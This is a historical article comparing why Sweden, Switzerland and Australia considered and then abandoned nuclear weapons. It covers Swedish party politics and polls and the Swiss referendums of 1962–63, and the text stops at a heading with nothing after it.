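# Democracies that abandoned nuclear weapons programs: Sweden, Switzerland and Australia

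## What the three countries planned and when they stopped

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia all considered acquiring nuclear weapons in the decades after the Second World War, but none of them built or bought one. In all three democracies, senior officers and some politicians wanted the bomb. Each country formally gave up the option by ratifying the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Sweden ratified it in 1970, Australia in 1973 and Switzerland in 1977. When a state able to build nuclear weapons decides not to, whether in one decision or several, this is usually called nuclear restraint. Historians and political scientists still disagree about what led to it in these countries.

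### What a bomb program needs

A state that wants its own bomb needs fissile material, a working weapon design, an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon, years of funding, and a political decision to go ahead. Fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction fast enough to explode, is usually the hardest to get. In practice, it means highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot be used as a bomb core. The useful isotope, uranium-235, makes up only about 0.7 percent. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside a working reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays mixed into the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. Before a country can use the plutonium, engineers must dissolve the fuel and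 separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

How easily a country can make plutonium for weapons depends heavily on the type of reactor. All the reactor types these countries considered need a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction keeps going. Ordinary ("light") water does this but also absorbs some of the neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched fuel to compensate. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. A heavy-water reactor can therefore run on natural uranium, and it is well suited to making weapons plutonium. Good weapons plutonium comes from fuel that has spent only a short time in the reactor. Operators of light-water power plants normally leave fuel in for years, and they have to shut the plant down to remove it.

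In the 1960s enriched uranium came mainly from the United States, and buyers had to promise not to use it for weapons. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb therefore had a reason to prefer heavy-water reactors fuelled with its own uranium. Swedish planners chose heavy water for this reason, according to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019).

Most of the weapons under discussion were tactical, meant for use against military forces on or near the battlefield rather than against cities and industry, as strategic weapons were. The term was loose. Swiss officers thought mainly of battlefield use, but the aircraft bombs Swiss planners listed in 1964 had yields of 60 to 100 kilotons, at least four times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

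### What joining the treaty meant

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) counts states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text under the title *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, non-nuclear members promise not to accept nuclear weapons from anyone, make them or seek help in making them. Under Article I, the nuclear powers promise not to hand weapons over or help others build them. Non-nuclear members also accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.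 A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

These articles do not prohibit a member from employing people who know how to build a bomb, or from running reactors that would help it build one faster. The treaty therefore left room for hedging, or keeping the ability to build a bomb later without deciding to build one. The record of Switzerland's ratification, in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), includes a Swiss declaration that the prohibitions do not cover energy production, research on future reactors or the making of isotopes.

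A government that signs a treaty announces that it means to join, but the state takes on the treaty's full obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. John Gorton, the Australian prime minister who agreed to sign, said his decision was "not to be taken in any way as a decision to ratify". Australia signed on 27 February 1970, six days before the treaty came into force. After that, a state that had not signed could join only by accession, a single step that bound it at once.

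Scholars differ on which act counts as giving up the bomb. Jonter dates Sweden's renunciation to its signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while Walsh (1997), in *Surprise Down Under*, a study based on then newly declassified Australian files, dates Australia's to ratification in 1973. Ratification is the better marker for comparing the three countries, because Australia ratified nearly three years after signing and Switzerland more than seven.

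### How far each country went

Of the three countries' efforts, Sweden's was most clearly a program. Within weeks of Hiroshima the Swedish military asked FOA, the new defense research institute, what the bomb meant for Sweden. In 1949 FOA divided the work with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company set up to develop civil nuclear power. FOA took the weapons research, and the company was to build the reactors and a reprocessing plant. By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could make a bomb if it had the plutonium, and its scientists designed a program to produce 100 tactical weapons. The company built two heavy-water reactors, Ågesta outside Stockholm and Marviken near Norrköping, though Marviken never went into operation.

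Jonter writes that by 1968 the two organizations had "in principle" assembled everything they needed, but the gaps he lists make that hard to accept literally. Sweden had much of the knowledge and industry, but no working production line. It had no reprocessing plant and no assured supply of heavy water, and engineers had not finished adapting the Lansen or Draken aircraft to carry a bomb.

Switzerland planned much more than it built. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a government history based partly on internal files, traces the effort from a study commission that the government appointed in 1946 to a 58-page report on domestic manufacture in November 1963. That same month, a planner on the General Staff estimated that a uranium bomb program would cost 720 million francs over 35 years and a plutonium program 2,100 million over 27.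 In 1964 the planners asked for 50 aircraft bombs as a first step. One paper discussed underground tests in Switzerland, at a site where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometers.

The physical side of the Swiss program was small. Switzerland had bought about ten tons of natural uranium from Belgium, and in 1960 it started up Diorit, a Swiss-built heavy-water research reactor. In June 1964 the government declined to spend 20 million francs on the next stage of nuclear weapons research and paid for one specialist instead. From 1969 to 1988 a working committee worked to keep Switzerland a threshold state, one that could build nuclear weapons quickly but has not. The committee met 27 times, and its work from 1970 to 1972 cost just under 68,000 francs, including salaries. Counted from 1945 to 1988, the Swiss program would be the longest of the three, but it was much smaller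 than its length suggests.

Australia first tried to buy nuclear weapons from Britain, which had been testing its own bombs on Australian territory since 1952 without sharing the weapons information. In November 1956 Australia's Defence Committee, its senior defense advisory body, recommended asking Britain for low-yield weapons that Australia would hold itself. Australian ministers and officers raised this with the British several times in 1957 and 1958. In 1961 the cabinet sought a British commitment to provide a nuclear capability if Australia ever needed one, but Australia never received any weapons.

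After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Australia turned its attention to making a bomb at home. In 1965 the cabinet ordered a new study, which included a cost estimate by the Department of Supply and the Australian Atomic Energy Commission (AAEC), the civil nuclear agency. In a top-secret note that June, *History of Australian Policy towards the Acquisition of a Nuclear Weapons Capability*, Evans (1965) wrote that Australia had supported disarmament but had been careful to leave the way open to a nuclear capability. By 1969 the government was planning a 500-megawatt power reactor at Jervis Bay with evident military potential, but never built it. Australia had only two research reactors. Some observers at the time concluded that it had decided to acquire the bomb, but Walsh thinks they were wrong. He presents evidence that ministers and officials were keeping the option open, in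 a country that was technically much further from a weapon than Sweden was.

### The dates side by side

The treaty dates below follow the register in the Dutch government's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Each ratification marks the formal renunciation.

| Year | Sweden | Switzerland | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | Military asks FOA for a report on the bomb | First studies begin | |
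| 1946 | | Government appoints a study commission on atomic energy | |
| 1949 | FOA and AB Atomenergi divide the work | | |
| 1952 | | | Britain begins nuclear tests in Australia |
| 1954 | Commander-in-chief publicly advocates nuclear weapons | | |
| 1956 | | | Defence Committee recommends asking Britain for weapons |
| 1957 | | Secret General Staff commission on acquiring weapons first meets | Ministers raise the request with British visitors |
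| 1958 | Parliament funds research on protection against nuclear attack; weapons decision stays open | Government declares that the army needs the most effective weapons, nuclear ones included | Prime ministers of Australia and Britain discuss the request |
| 1961 | Prime minister privately turns against acquisition | | Cabinet seeks access to British weapons on demand |
| 1962–63 | | Voters reject two proposals to limit nuclear weapons; planners estimate costs | Government orders the nuclear-capable F-111 aircraft |
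| 1964 | | Government cuts planning to one specialist | |
| 1965 | Commander-in-chief calls the decision a political matter | | Cabinet orders a study that includes a home-built bomb |
| 1968 | **Signs the NPT, 19 August** | | Cabinet divides over the NPT |
| 1969 | | **Signs the NPT, 27 November** | Government plans the Jervis Bay reactor |
| 1970 | **Ratifies, 9 January** | | **Signs the NPT, 27 February** |
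| 1973 | | | **Ratifies, 23 January** |
| 1977 | | **Ratifies, 9 March** | |
| 1988 | | Government dissolves the last working committee | |

Benno Zogg's chapter on Switzerland in Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* gives 17 November 1969 as the date Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is presumably a slip for 27 November, because Zogg also writes that Switzerland signed a day before West Germany, which signed on the 28th.

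### Who could say no

The Social Democratic Party governed Sweden throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and Tage Erlander was prime minister from 1946 to 1969. The Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, had to approve money for nuclear research. Erlander also wanted the agreement of the Liberal and Centre parties on this subject, partly because his own party was divided.

Switzerland is governed by the Federal Council, which has seven members from the main parties, rather than by a cabinet under a prime minister. The system is called "collegial" because the members decide collectively and look for consensus. Citizens can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures for a popular initiative, which passes only with a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the Swiss federal states. The two nuclear initiatives, in which only men could vote, won neither majority.

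In Australia's cabinet government, ministers sit in parliament, belong to the party or coalition that controls its lower house, and decide major questions together in private. A coalition of the Liberal and Country parties governed throughout the period when Australia pursued a nuclear option, under four successive Liberal prime ministers: Robert Menzies, Harold Holt, Gorton and William McMahon. The armed services and departments typically sent proposals to cabinet through the Defence Committee. The Labor Party, which had long favored ratifying the NPT, won the December 1972 election and ratified the treaty within weeks.

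Political scientists would describe these differences in terms of veto points, which are stages at which a person or body can block a policy, such as a budget vote, a party executive or a referendum. A bomb program has to pass many of them because it needs approval first for research, then for reactors and finally for the weapons themselves. A block may not last, however. Australia's Ministry of Defence sought to revive the weapons purchase four times between November 1957 and September 1958. Vetoes can also keep a nuclear option open. The Australian cabinet was too divided to act on the NPT from March 1968 to February 1970, and the country remained free to build a bomb during that time.

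### The competing explanations

One explanation of why the three countries stopped is that political parties and public opinion made the bomb a dangerous cause for a government to take up. Another is that armed services and finance ministries did not want to give up aircraft and other equipment to fund nuclear weapons. Walsh mainly emphasizes leaders and officials, arguing that rival departments fought over policy and each change of prime minister shifted the balance between them. An economic explanation is that light-water reactors running on cheap American fuel drew the civil industry away from the technology that would have supplied the plutonium. The last explanation is that American protection made a national bomb seem less necessary and American pressure made it harder to pursue.

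## Sweden: a governing party divided over the bomb

Sweden best supports the view that parties and public opinion stopped nuclear weapons programs. In the mid-1950s the prime minister, the defense minister and the military command all wanted nuclear weapons. When parliament debated the subject in 1968, no member argued for acquiring them. In between, the governing Social Democrats quarreled over the issue, their women's federation defied the party leadership, and public opinion shifted from slightly in favor of the bomb to heavily against it.

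In a 1954 report known as ÖB-54, the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, argued that Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons, mainly to use against an invading force but also to deter an attack. Until then only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists had discussed the idea. Jonter dates the serious public debate from this report. *Kampanjen mot atomvapen och det tidiga 1960-talets svenska protestrepertoar*, Ericsson and Gustafsson's history of the Swedish anti-nuclear marches, dates it from 1957, when the commander-in-chief formally asked for production to begin. If the later date is right, public opinion had less time to influence Tage Erlander, the prime minister, who had doubts of his own by the end of that year.

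By 1955 the Conservatives wanted the weapons, the Liberals leaned toward them but had not committed, and the Centre Party had not taken a position. The governing Social Democrats had leading members on both sides, as well as a pacifist wing that opposed any expansion of the armed forces. This division was the main political obstacle to a bomb program, because if the party had united behind Erlander's original view, it could have passed one with Conservative votes, and probably with Liberal ones too.

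The opponents included Östen Undén, the foreign minister and one of the most powerful members of the government, who circulated a memorandum to his colleagues against acquiring the bomb. He wanted Sweden to work for international disarmament instead. As Jonter explains in his chapter for Lottaz and Iwama, Undén thought that Swedish nuclear weapons could provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear strike. This security argument later turned out to be close to Erlander's own.

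### The party board meeting of February 1956

Erlander had hoped to settle the question of the bomb within his party before bargaining with the Liberals and Conservatives. The Conservatives spoiled that plan by pressing for the bomb in public. The government held its first meeting on the question in November 1955, and the Social Democratic party board discussed it in February 1956.

Before the board met, Erlander talked to leading colleagues on both sides and drafted a proposal that he hoped would prevent a deadlock. He recommended that the party put off the decision because the government did not yet know enough about what production would require and did not need to decide before 1958. He also argued that a Swedish decision to build the bomb would complicate the nuclear disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and probably encourage other countries to follow.

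The government called its policy of postponing the decision while research continued "freedom of action." The delay allowed supporters of the bomb to continue technical preparations and opponents to organize and press for disarmament abroad.

The discussion was heated. Inga Thorsson, who had chaired the Federation of Social Democratic Women since 1952, told the board that her organization would publicly oppose Swedish nuclear weapons. She had learned of the military's plans from Ulla Lindström, the only woman in Erlander's government, according to Gunnel Karlsson's entry *Inga Margarethe Thorsson* in Svenskt kvinnobiografiskt lexikon. Party leaders expected the federation to stay silent until the party had a position, and critics accused it of disloyalty. Erlander persuaded the board to postpone the decision until 1958. Thorsson and Lindström left the meeting in protest.

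Erlander had arrived with the proposal to postpone, so it was not a response to the walkout. The division he had found in his earlier conversations probably persuaded him. Thorsson's declaration mattered more for what came next, because it meant that an organized part of the governing party would spend the next two years campaigning against acquiring the bomb.

### From the women's federation to a national campaign

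Ericsson and Gustafsson write that the federation led the early opposition and that critics called its members irrational and emotional. Many Social Democratic men thought the women should keep to "women's" subjects and leave defense alone. The federation held its position, and the fight encouraged it to make demands in other fields that men had treated as their own. Under Thorsson, who remained chair until 1964, its membership grew to more than 70,000, the highest it had ever been.

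The opponents also worked through parliament. In April 1958 the government proposed a bill to fund "protection research", which was officially limited to defense against nuclear attack. Thorsson, Torbrink and colleagues (1958) submitted a motion asking the committee handling the bill to take account of their arguments. At least 25 members of the second chamber signed, and nearly half of them were men, so resistance in parliament was by then not confined to the women's federation. Their request was mild, since they did not ask parliament to reject the bill.

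Outside the parties, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition in 1958 that became the basis of the Action Group against a Swedish Atomic Bomb, or AMSA. Ericsson and Gustafsson trace the group to a book published that year by the writer Per Anders Fogelström and a reserve officer, Roland Morell. The two men imagined a Sweden without nuclear weapons, and perhaps without any military defense, that would give far more aid to poor countries and rely on the resulting goodwill to discourage an attack.

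Historians describe AMSA's membership differently. Jonter writes that it recruited across a fairly broad political spectrum but barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that opponents and the press could not discredit it. Ericsson and Gustafsson count barely more than 20 members, who kept the group small and closed to avoid people with communist connections. Both accounts may be right if Jonter means the range of members' politics rather than their number. AMSA depended on the reputations of people such as Barbro Alving, a celebrated journalist at the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, and the novelist Sara Lidman. They wrote pamphlets and articles, gave lectures and took part in debates.

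Their arguments were often moral. Lidman (1958), in *Tal vid opinionsmöte mot svensk atombomb*, a speech for a protest meeting that October, said it was wrong to drop atomic bombs, to threaten to use them or to make them. Lidman argued that by acquiring such weapons, Swedes would accept that someone might use them. This reasoning ruled out even a small tactical arsenal kept for defense, whereas Undén's argument depended on how the Soviet Union would react.

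Labor unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups also joined the opposition. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959, according to a count Jonter takes from Per Ahlmark's 1965 book on the debate. The count doesn't show which side was winning. Herbert Tingsten, one of the bomb's best-known supporters, was also making his case in *Dagens Nyheter*.

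Street protests came late, stayed small and put little pressure on the Swedish government. AMSA did almost nothing after 1960, and in January 1961 its members declined to lead a march because they thought the time was not right. Bertil Svahnström, a member who disagreed, helped to found a separate organization, the Campaign against Nuclear Weapons, that May. Its first march, in September 1961, drew 400 to 500 people to an FOA site at Ursvik, near Stockholm, compared with about 40,000 at the equivalent British march the year before. Svahnström complained in a letter that the Social Democrats were so hostile to the idea that they might forbid their members to take part.

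### What the polls can show

Jonter's figures show a large change in public opinion:

| Year | For Swedish nuclear weapons | Against | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| 1967 | 19% | 73% | not given |

Opposition to the bomb grew by 33 percentage points between 1957 and 1965, while the undecided share shrank by only ten. Most of the growth must therefore correspond to the 23-point fall in support, whether because individuals changed their minds or because younger voters replaced older ones.

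The figures call for some caution because Jonter names neither the pollster nor the wording of the question. A question about tactical weapons for use against an invasion might well get a different answer from one about "the atomic bomb". Swedish researchers asked voters about the bomb in a survey around the 1957 pension referendum, according to Researchdata.se's *Referendum study 1957*, but nothing links that survey to the 40 percent figure. Small differences in wording are unlikely to explain a swing this large, though they could easily have affected the narrow 1957 lead.

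Contemporaries described that lead as bigger than it was. In January 1958 Tingsten wrote that supporters of the bomb were the majority in every population group "apart from women". Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's disarmament diplomacy in the 1960s, told parliament in 1969 that most Swedes had been in favor in the late 1950s. In the 1957 poll, supporters were a majority only among people who had an opinion, at about 53 percent.

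The larger problem is that the first two polls were eight years apart. Erlander made his decision between them, so these figures cannot show whether the public changed its mind before he did.

### How Erlander changed his mind

Erlander wrote in his memoirs that he had supported a Swedish bomb for several years in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He understood the subject better than most heads of government. He had studied some physics at university, and his old college friend Torsten Gustafson, a professor of physics at Lund, advised him on nuclear matters. He read scientific papers and discussed the civilian and military uses of nuclear research with the physicists Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett.

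Erlander's doubts began in 1957. His memoirs, published almost twenty years later, describe a gradual change brought about by "reading, discussing and thinking", though he may have preferred to remember it that way. Undén's diary is better evidence because it dates from the time. *スウェーデンと原爆* ("Sweden and the atomic bomb"), a Japanese-language paper (Jonter, 2020), quotes an entry from December 1957 in which Erlander told Undén that he used to favor tactical nuclear weapons for the Swedish forces but was now almost opposed to them.

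At that point AMSA did not exist and supporters of the bomb still had a slight lead in the polls, so public opinion is less likely to have caused Erlander's first doubts. Pressure from his own party could still have caused them. He had been dealing with its split for two years, and he worried in his diary that the conflict could break the party apart.

Erlander did not publicly oppose the bomb, and Jonter writes that he did not share his new view with other Social Democratic leaders either, though Undén evidently knew. He still put agreement across the parties first. In 1961 he told Undén that he now believed nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. By then his position was very close to the one Undén had taken in the mid-1950s.

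Jonter has explained Erlander's handling of the public debate in two ways. According to his 2019 article, Erlander opened the question to politicians, the press and peace groups in order to stay neutral, and this let the critics in his party campaign. According to the 2020 paper, he felt obliged to open it because factions in the party and the growing movement outside were criticizing him heavily. Erlander let the opposition grow in the first account and responded to it in the second. Both could be true of different months, and a prime minister worried about a split had reason to give way before anyone could force him to.

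### Disarmament as an alternative policy

Undén also gave the opponents a policy to support. Sweden joined the UN Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests that month. In October 1961 Undén asked the General Assembly to back an "atom-free club" of states that would promise not to make, acquire or store nuclear weapons. He hoped that together they could press the nuclear powers to negotiate a test ban. The Assembly adopted a resolution based on his plan that December with 58 votes in favor, although the United States and most of its NATO allies opposed it. In its reply to the UN, the Swedish government offered to join a nuclear-free zone covering as much of Europe as possible, provided the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing.

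Undén had asked Myrdal, a sociologist just back from serving as ambassador to India, to work out what else Sweden could do. From March 1962 she led the Swedish delegation at the new Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The Americans had suggested Sweden as a member partly to strengthen Swedish opponents of a bomb.

The test-ban talks in Geneva had stalled over inspection. The United States wanted international checks, while the Soviet Union at first wanted each side to inspect itself. Swedish scientists had concluded that instruments could detect tests from a distance, and Myrdal's delegation used their work to argue for a compromise. Much of this expertise came from the weapons program, and one member of the delegation was an FOA research engineer. The superpowers agreed in 1963 to ban all tests except those underground. Jonter thinks the Swedish effort helped but calls it naive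 to think it alone changed the American position, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had given the Americans their own reasons to change it.

Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a state could still develop a bomb, but only without testing or by testing only underground. When the government consulted the party leaders in August 1963, the military's representative, General Almgren, said that Sweden would keep more real freedom of action by staying out. Gunnar Heckscher, the new Conservative leader, supported signing anyway. Some Conservatives said in parliament that Sweden could still acquire nuclear weapons if the world became more dangerous.

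Torsten Nilsson, who had wanted the bomb as defense minister, succeeded Undén as foreign minister in 1962. He and Myrdal warned publicly that Sweden might become a nuclear power if the superpowers failed to agree on a test ban, and they made similar threats during the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1965 Myrdal proposed combining that treaty with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, so that the nuclear powers would also have to give something up. The superpowers rejected the package but accepted Article VI, the promise to negotiate toward disarmament.

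Jonter and Rosengren (2012), in *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*, describe a "double-track policy" in which Sweden worked for an international treaty while keeping the option of a bomb in case the effort failed. So the diplomacy of the early 1960s does not prove that the government had already given up on nuclear weapons. But it did make choosing the bomb harder, because by the middle of the decade Swedish ministers had spent years telling other governments that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered everyone.

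### Did opinion move the leaders?

Going by the available dates, the split in the party came first, followed by the postponement, Erlander's private doubts, the national campaign and, last, the lopsided polls. This order fits much better with the view that opponents inside the governing party prevented an early decision in favor, and that the public turned against the bomb while the question remained open. It is hard to reconcile with the view that the public forced a reluctant government to give up the bomb.

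Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, goes further and argues that the leaders themselves helped turn the public against nuclear weapons through years of official speeches about disarmament and neutrality. The leaders were then unwilling to face the political consequences of building the weapons. Jonter gives this some support when he writes that Undén greatly influenced Swedish opinion. But Thorsson had declared her federation's opposition almost a year before Sweden proposed its test moratorium, so official diplomacy cannot explain where the resistance began. Cole's argument works better for the 1960s. Cole also gives weight to the cost of the weapons and to a Soviet warning that no nuclear deterrent could be "neutral".

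Jonter lists several causes of the reversal, including public opposition, tension between the civil and military sides of the nuclear program, and American policy. But he considers Prime Minister Erlander the decisive figure, and finds it hard to imagine the reversal without his "skillful management". When a party committee under Erlander recommended further delay in 1959, all eighteen members agreed, including Thorsson and Undén on one side of the issue and Per Edvin Sköld on the other. At the time, *Ett steg i rätt riktning*, an article in the conservative journal Svensk Tidskrift, called the report an attempt to reconcile incompatible positions and credited the result to Erlander's tactical ability.

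The 1959 compromise also restrained the women's federation to some extent, Ericsson and Gustafsson write, because party policy was now to wait. Thorsson had left parliament by then. In 1958 Erlander had urged her to become Stockholm's commissioner for social welfare, a post she turned down at first, and in 1962 she went to Tel Aviv as ambassador. Lindström wrote unhappily in her diary that the party was exporting the most competent chair the federation would ever have. This is weak evidence that Erlander wanted a critic out of the way. He had told Thorsson that the first woman offered the Stockholm job should not refuse it, and she continued to lead the federation until 1964.

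Karlsson claims that Thorsson was the catalyst for women's opposition to the bomb, which is more modest than claiming that she stopped it. Without the federation, Undén would still have opposed the weapons in cabinet, but he would have had far less organized support in the party, and Erlander could have overruled him with less political damage. If Erlander had not delayed, the federation would have faced a decision in 1956, when the prime minister still favored the bomb and the public had not yet turned against it, and might well have lost.

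The bomb's opponents within the party therefore seem to have mattered most between 1956 and 1958, when Erlander was still giving up his earlier support for it and a united party could have had the weapons approved. By 1961 he had his own reasons for opposing them. The shift in public opinion probably did more to keep later governments from reopening the question than to settle it.

Myrdal, too, gave the campaigners only part of the credit. When parliament debated ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1969, she described how the polls had moved and attributed the shift to a change in military thinking. The superpowers' arsenals had grown beyond anything a small country could match, so a Swedish bomb no longer looked useful even as a weapon.

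## Switzerland: voters twice refuse to limit nuclear weapons

Swiss opponents of nuclear weapons could force a national vote on amending the constitution. They did so in 1962, and their Social Democratic rivals did so with a milder proposal in 1963. Both proposals lost by wide margins. The Swiss case is hard to reconcile with the view that publics restrain governments, because voters had a direct way to stop a nuclear weapons program and declined to use it, yet the country never built a bomb.

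### Two proposals from one quarrel

In the 1950s, a popular initiative needed 50,000 signatures. The government reported on the text, parliament recommended a yes or a no, and the voters decided. To pass, an initiative needed a majority of both voters and cantons. There were then 22 cantonal votes, with six half-cantons holding half a vote each. A small rural canton with a full vote counted as much as Zurich, so a proposal could win a majority of voters and still fail.

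*Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010) traces the Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament to a conference of peace organizations in May 1958. The movement began collecting signatures that October, three months after the Federal Council had publicly said the army needed nuclear weapons, and submitted its initiative in April 1959. Almost 40 percent of the signatures came from Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel, three French-speaking cantons with about 15 percent of the Swiss population.

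The movement wanted a new Article 20bis in the constitution to ban the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of all nuclear weapons and their components on Swiss territory. Read literally, the article covered other countries' weapons as well as Swiss ones. Neither the government nor parliament could have lifted the ban without winning another national vote.

Well-known Social Democrats had helped found the movement, and the right wing of their party responded with a public statement against the initiative. The party held a special congress in Lucerne in October 1958 to repair the split. Delegates opposed the ban and launched a competing initiative, which the party submitted in July 1959 with 63,565 valid signatures. It would have required a popular vote on any decision to equip the army with nuclear weapons, without prohibiting them.

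The Swedish Social Democrats had dealt with a similar split by postponing the decision, while the Swiss party proposed to let voters decide. The Swedish party also ran the government, so its internal compromise became national policy. The Swiss party had no seats on the Federal Council when it held its congress, and from December 1959 it had two of the seven.

### The vote on a ban

In July 1961 the Federal Council advised voters to reject the ban. It found nothing in international law, ethics or Swiss neutrality that ruled out acquiring nuclear weapons, and it thought they would help deter an attack. It also judged that using them would not endanger the Swiss population much more than a conventional war would. The upper house of parliament opposed the initiative unanimously, and only six members of the lower house supported it.

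Nationally, the movement's only allies were the Swiss Peace Council and the Party of Labour, the Swiss communist party. The center-right parties almost unanimously opposed the ban, and the officers' association campaigned hard against it. The Social Democrats also officially recommended a no vote, but all their branches in the mainly French-speaking cantons and in Italian-speaking Ticino told supporters to vote yes. Protestant clergy and scientists spoke on both sides.

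Campaigners for the ban called nuclear defense collective suicide. They said a bomb would make a small country a target without frightening anyone, and that acquiring one would breach neutrality and draw Switzerland toward NATO. Their opponents argued that only a strong army could protect neutrality. They also called a ban premature, saying that small, "clean" nuclear weapons suited to a defensive army would soon be available.

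The movement answered charges that it was serving communist propaganda by saying that its motive was pacifism. AMSA's campaigners in Sweden had kept communists out of prominent positions to avoid this accusation. The Swiss movement was more exposed to it because its only party ally at the national level was the Party of Labour, though no available figures show how many votes it lost as a result.

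| | Ban on nuclear weapons | Mandatory referendum before acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 1 April 1962 | 26 May 1963 |
| Yes votes | 286,895 (34.8%) | 274,061 (37.8%) |
| No votes | 537,138 | 451,238 |
| Cantons in favor | 4 | 4½ |
| Cantons against | 18 | 17½ |
| Turnout | 55.6% | 48.8% |

In 1962 the ban won 70.7 percent of the vote in Neuchâtel, 63.7 percent in Vaud, 60.5 percent in Geneva and 52.8 percent in Ticino. Every German-speaking canton rejected it, and in parts of central Switzerland support was well below 20 percent. Language explains only part of the pattern, since Fribourg and Valais, which are mostly French-speaking, voted no.

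The Swiss results may understate how many adults opposed the bomb, because only men could vote and women had led the early opposition in Sweden. But if women had voted in the same numbers as men, about 65 percent of them would have had to support the ban for it to reach half the national vote, and the initiative would still have needed to win seven or eight more cantons.

### Should voters decide on weapons?

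The Federal Council waited until after the first vote to respond to the Social Democratic initiative, partly because a ban would have made the initiative pointless. It set out its objections in June 1962 in its *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren für das Entscheidungsrecht*. The government wanted to keep the existing system. Under Article 87 of the 1907 law on military organization, parliament decided which weapons the army should have, and citizens could not challenge its decision in a referendum.

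The government objected partly on constitutional grounds. Switzerland held compulsory national votes only on changes to the constitution. Ordinary laws went to a vote only if enough citizens or eight cantons asked for one, and the government thought it wrong to invent a new popular right for a single subject. It also found the wording vague. "Nuclear weapons of any kind" might include nuclear-powered tanks, and it was unclear whether voters would decide once, on the principle, or again before every purchase.

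The government also objected on practical grounds that a compulsory vote would cause a potentially fatal delay, even when nobody opposed the weapons. It added that scientists and companies were unlikely to begin expensive development work if voters might reject the result. This implies that the government expected a referendum requirement to give voters a real veto, which could discourage a bomb program years before any vote.

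Many members of parliament hoped to avoid a second campaign. In September 1962 a committee of the lower house split 11 to 11 on whether to ask the government to study a compromise, and the chairman broke the tie in favor. Under the compromise, a decision to acquire nuclear weapons would go to the voters only if enough citizens demanded it, as with an ordinary law.

The Federal Council replied on 15 November, just after the Cuban missile crisis. In the passages that Stussi-Lauterburg reproduces, the Council called it irresponsible to expose such a decision to the "passionate atmosphere of a public referendum". It also warned that voters might decide wrongly if the details of the weapons were kept secret from them, but that if the authorities published those details, a foreign supplier might refuse to deliver or an enemy might learn enough to make the weapons less effective. It argued that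 parliamentary committees could receive all the necessary information and discuss it calmly.

This persuaded the committee to reject the compromise by 12 votes to 11 on 28 November. Ten members then put forward their own motion to rewrite Article 87. Its text appears in the Swiss Parliament's *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen* (1962), the record of the debate on 13 December. Under the motion, Parliament would still have made the final decision on armaments in general, but the first decision to equip the army with weapons or ammunition whose destructive effect came from nuclear energy would have been open to a referendum. The Federal Council would have made the later decisions needed to carry it out.

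The chairman, Alfred Borel, had signed the motion himself, and he reported the arguments of both sides:

- **Secrecy.** Supporters of the motion answered that citizens would vote only on the principle of nuclear armament, and that publicly known facts mattered more to that question than confidential ones.
- **Speed.** In normal times, they said, acquiring nuclear weapons would take years anyway. In an emergency the government could use its emergency powers.
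- **Passion.** They saw no reason why this decision should be harder for voters than, for example, whether to associate with the European Common Market.

The reply on speed was strong because the General Staff's own plans for a homemade arsenal stretched over decades, so waiting a few months for a vote would hardly have mattered. Delay could have mattered more if Switzerland were buying finished weapons in a crisis. But Hayoz, who presented the majority's case in German, had a fair objection to relying on emergency powers. He said it was not quite honest to champion the people's right to decide while planning to bypass them in an emergency.

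The government's argument about secrecy was stronger, because voters could not easily judge a weapon's usefulness without knowing what it could do. But its confidence in parliament as the well-informed alternative proved misplaced. In 1964, after the Mirage fighter went over budget, a parliamentary inquiry found that parliament had been misled.

Not everyone who supported a referendum opposed the bomb. Willi Bretscher, editor of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and a member of the center-right Free Democrats, was one of the motion's main sponsors. In December 1963 he told the chamber that Switzerland could continue examining its own nuclear armament even after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Social Democrats would have withdrawn their initiative in return for the compromise, but too few other center-right members supported it, and parliament sent the initiative to the voters with a recommendation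 to reject it.

### The second campaign

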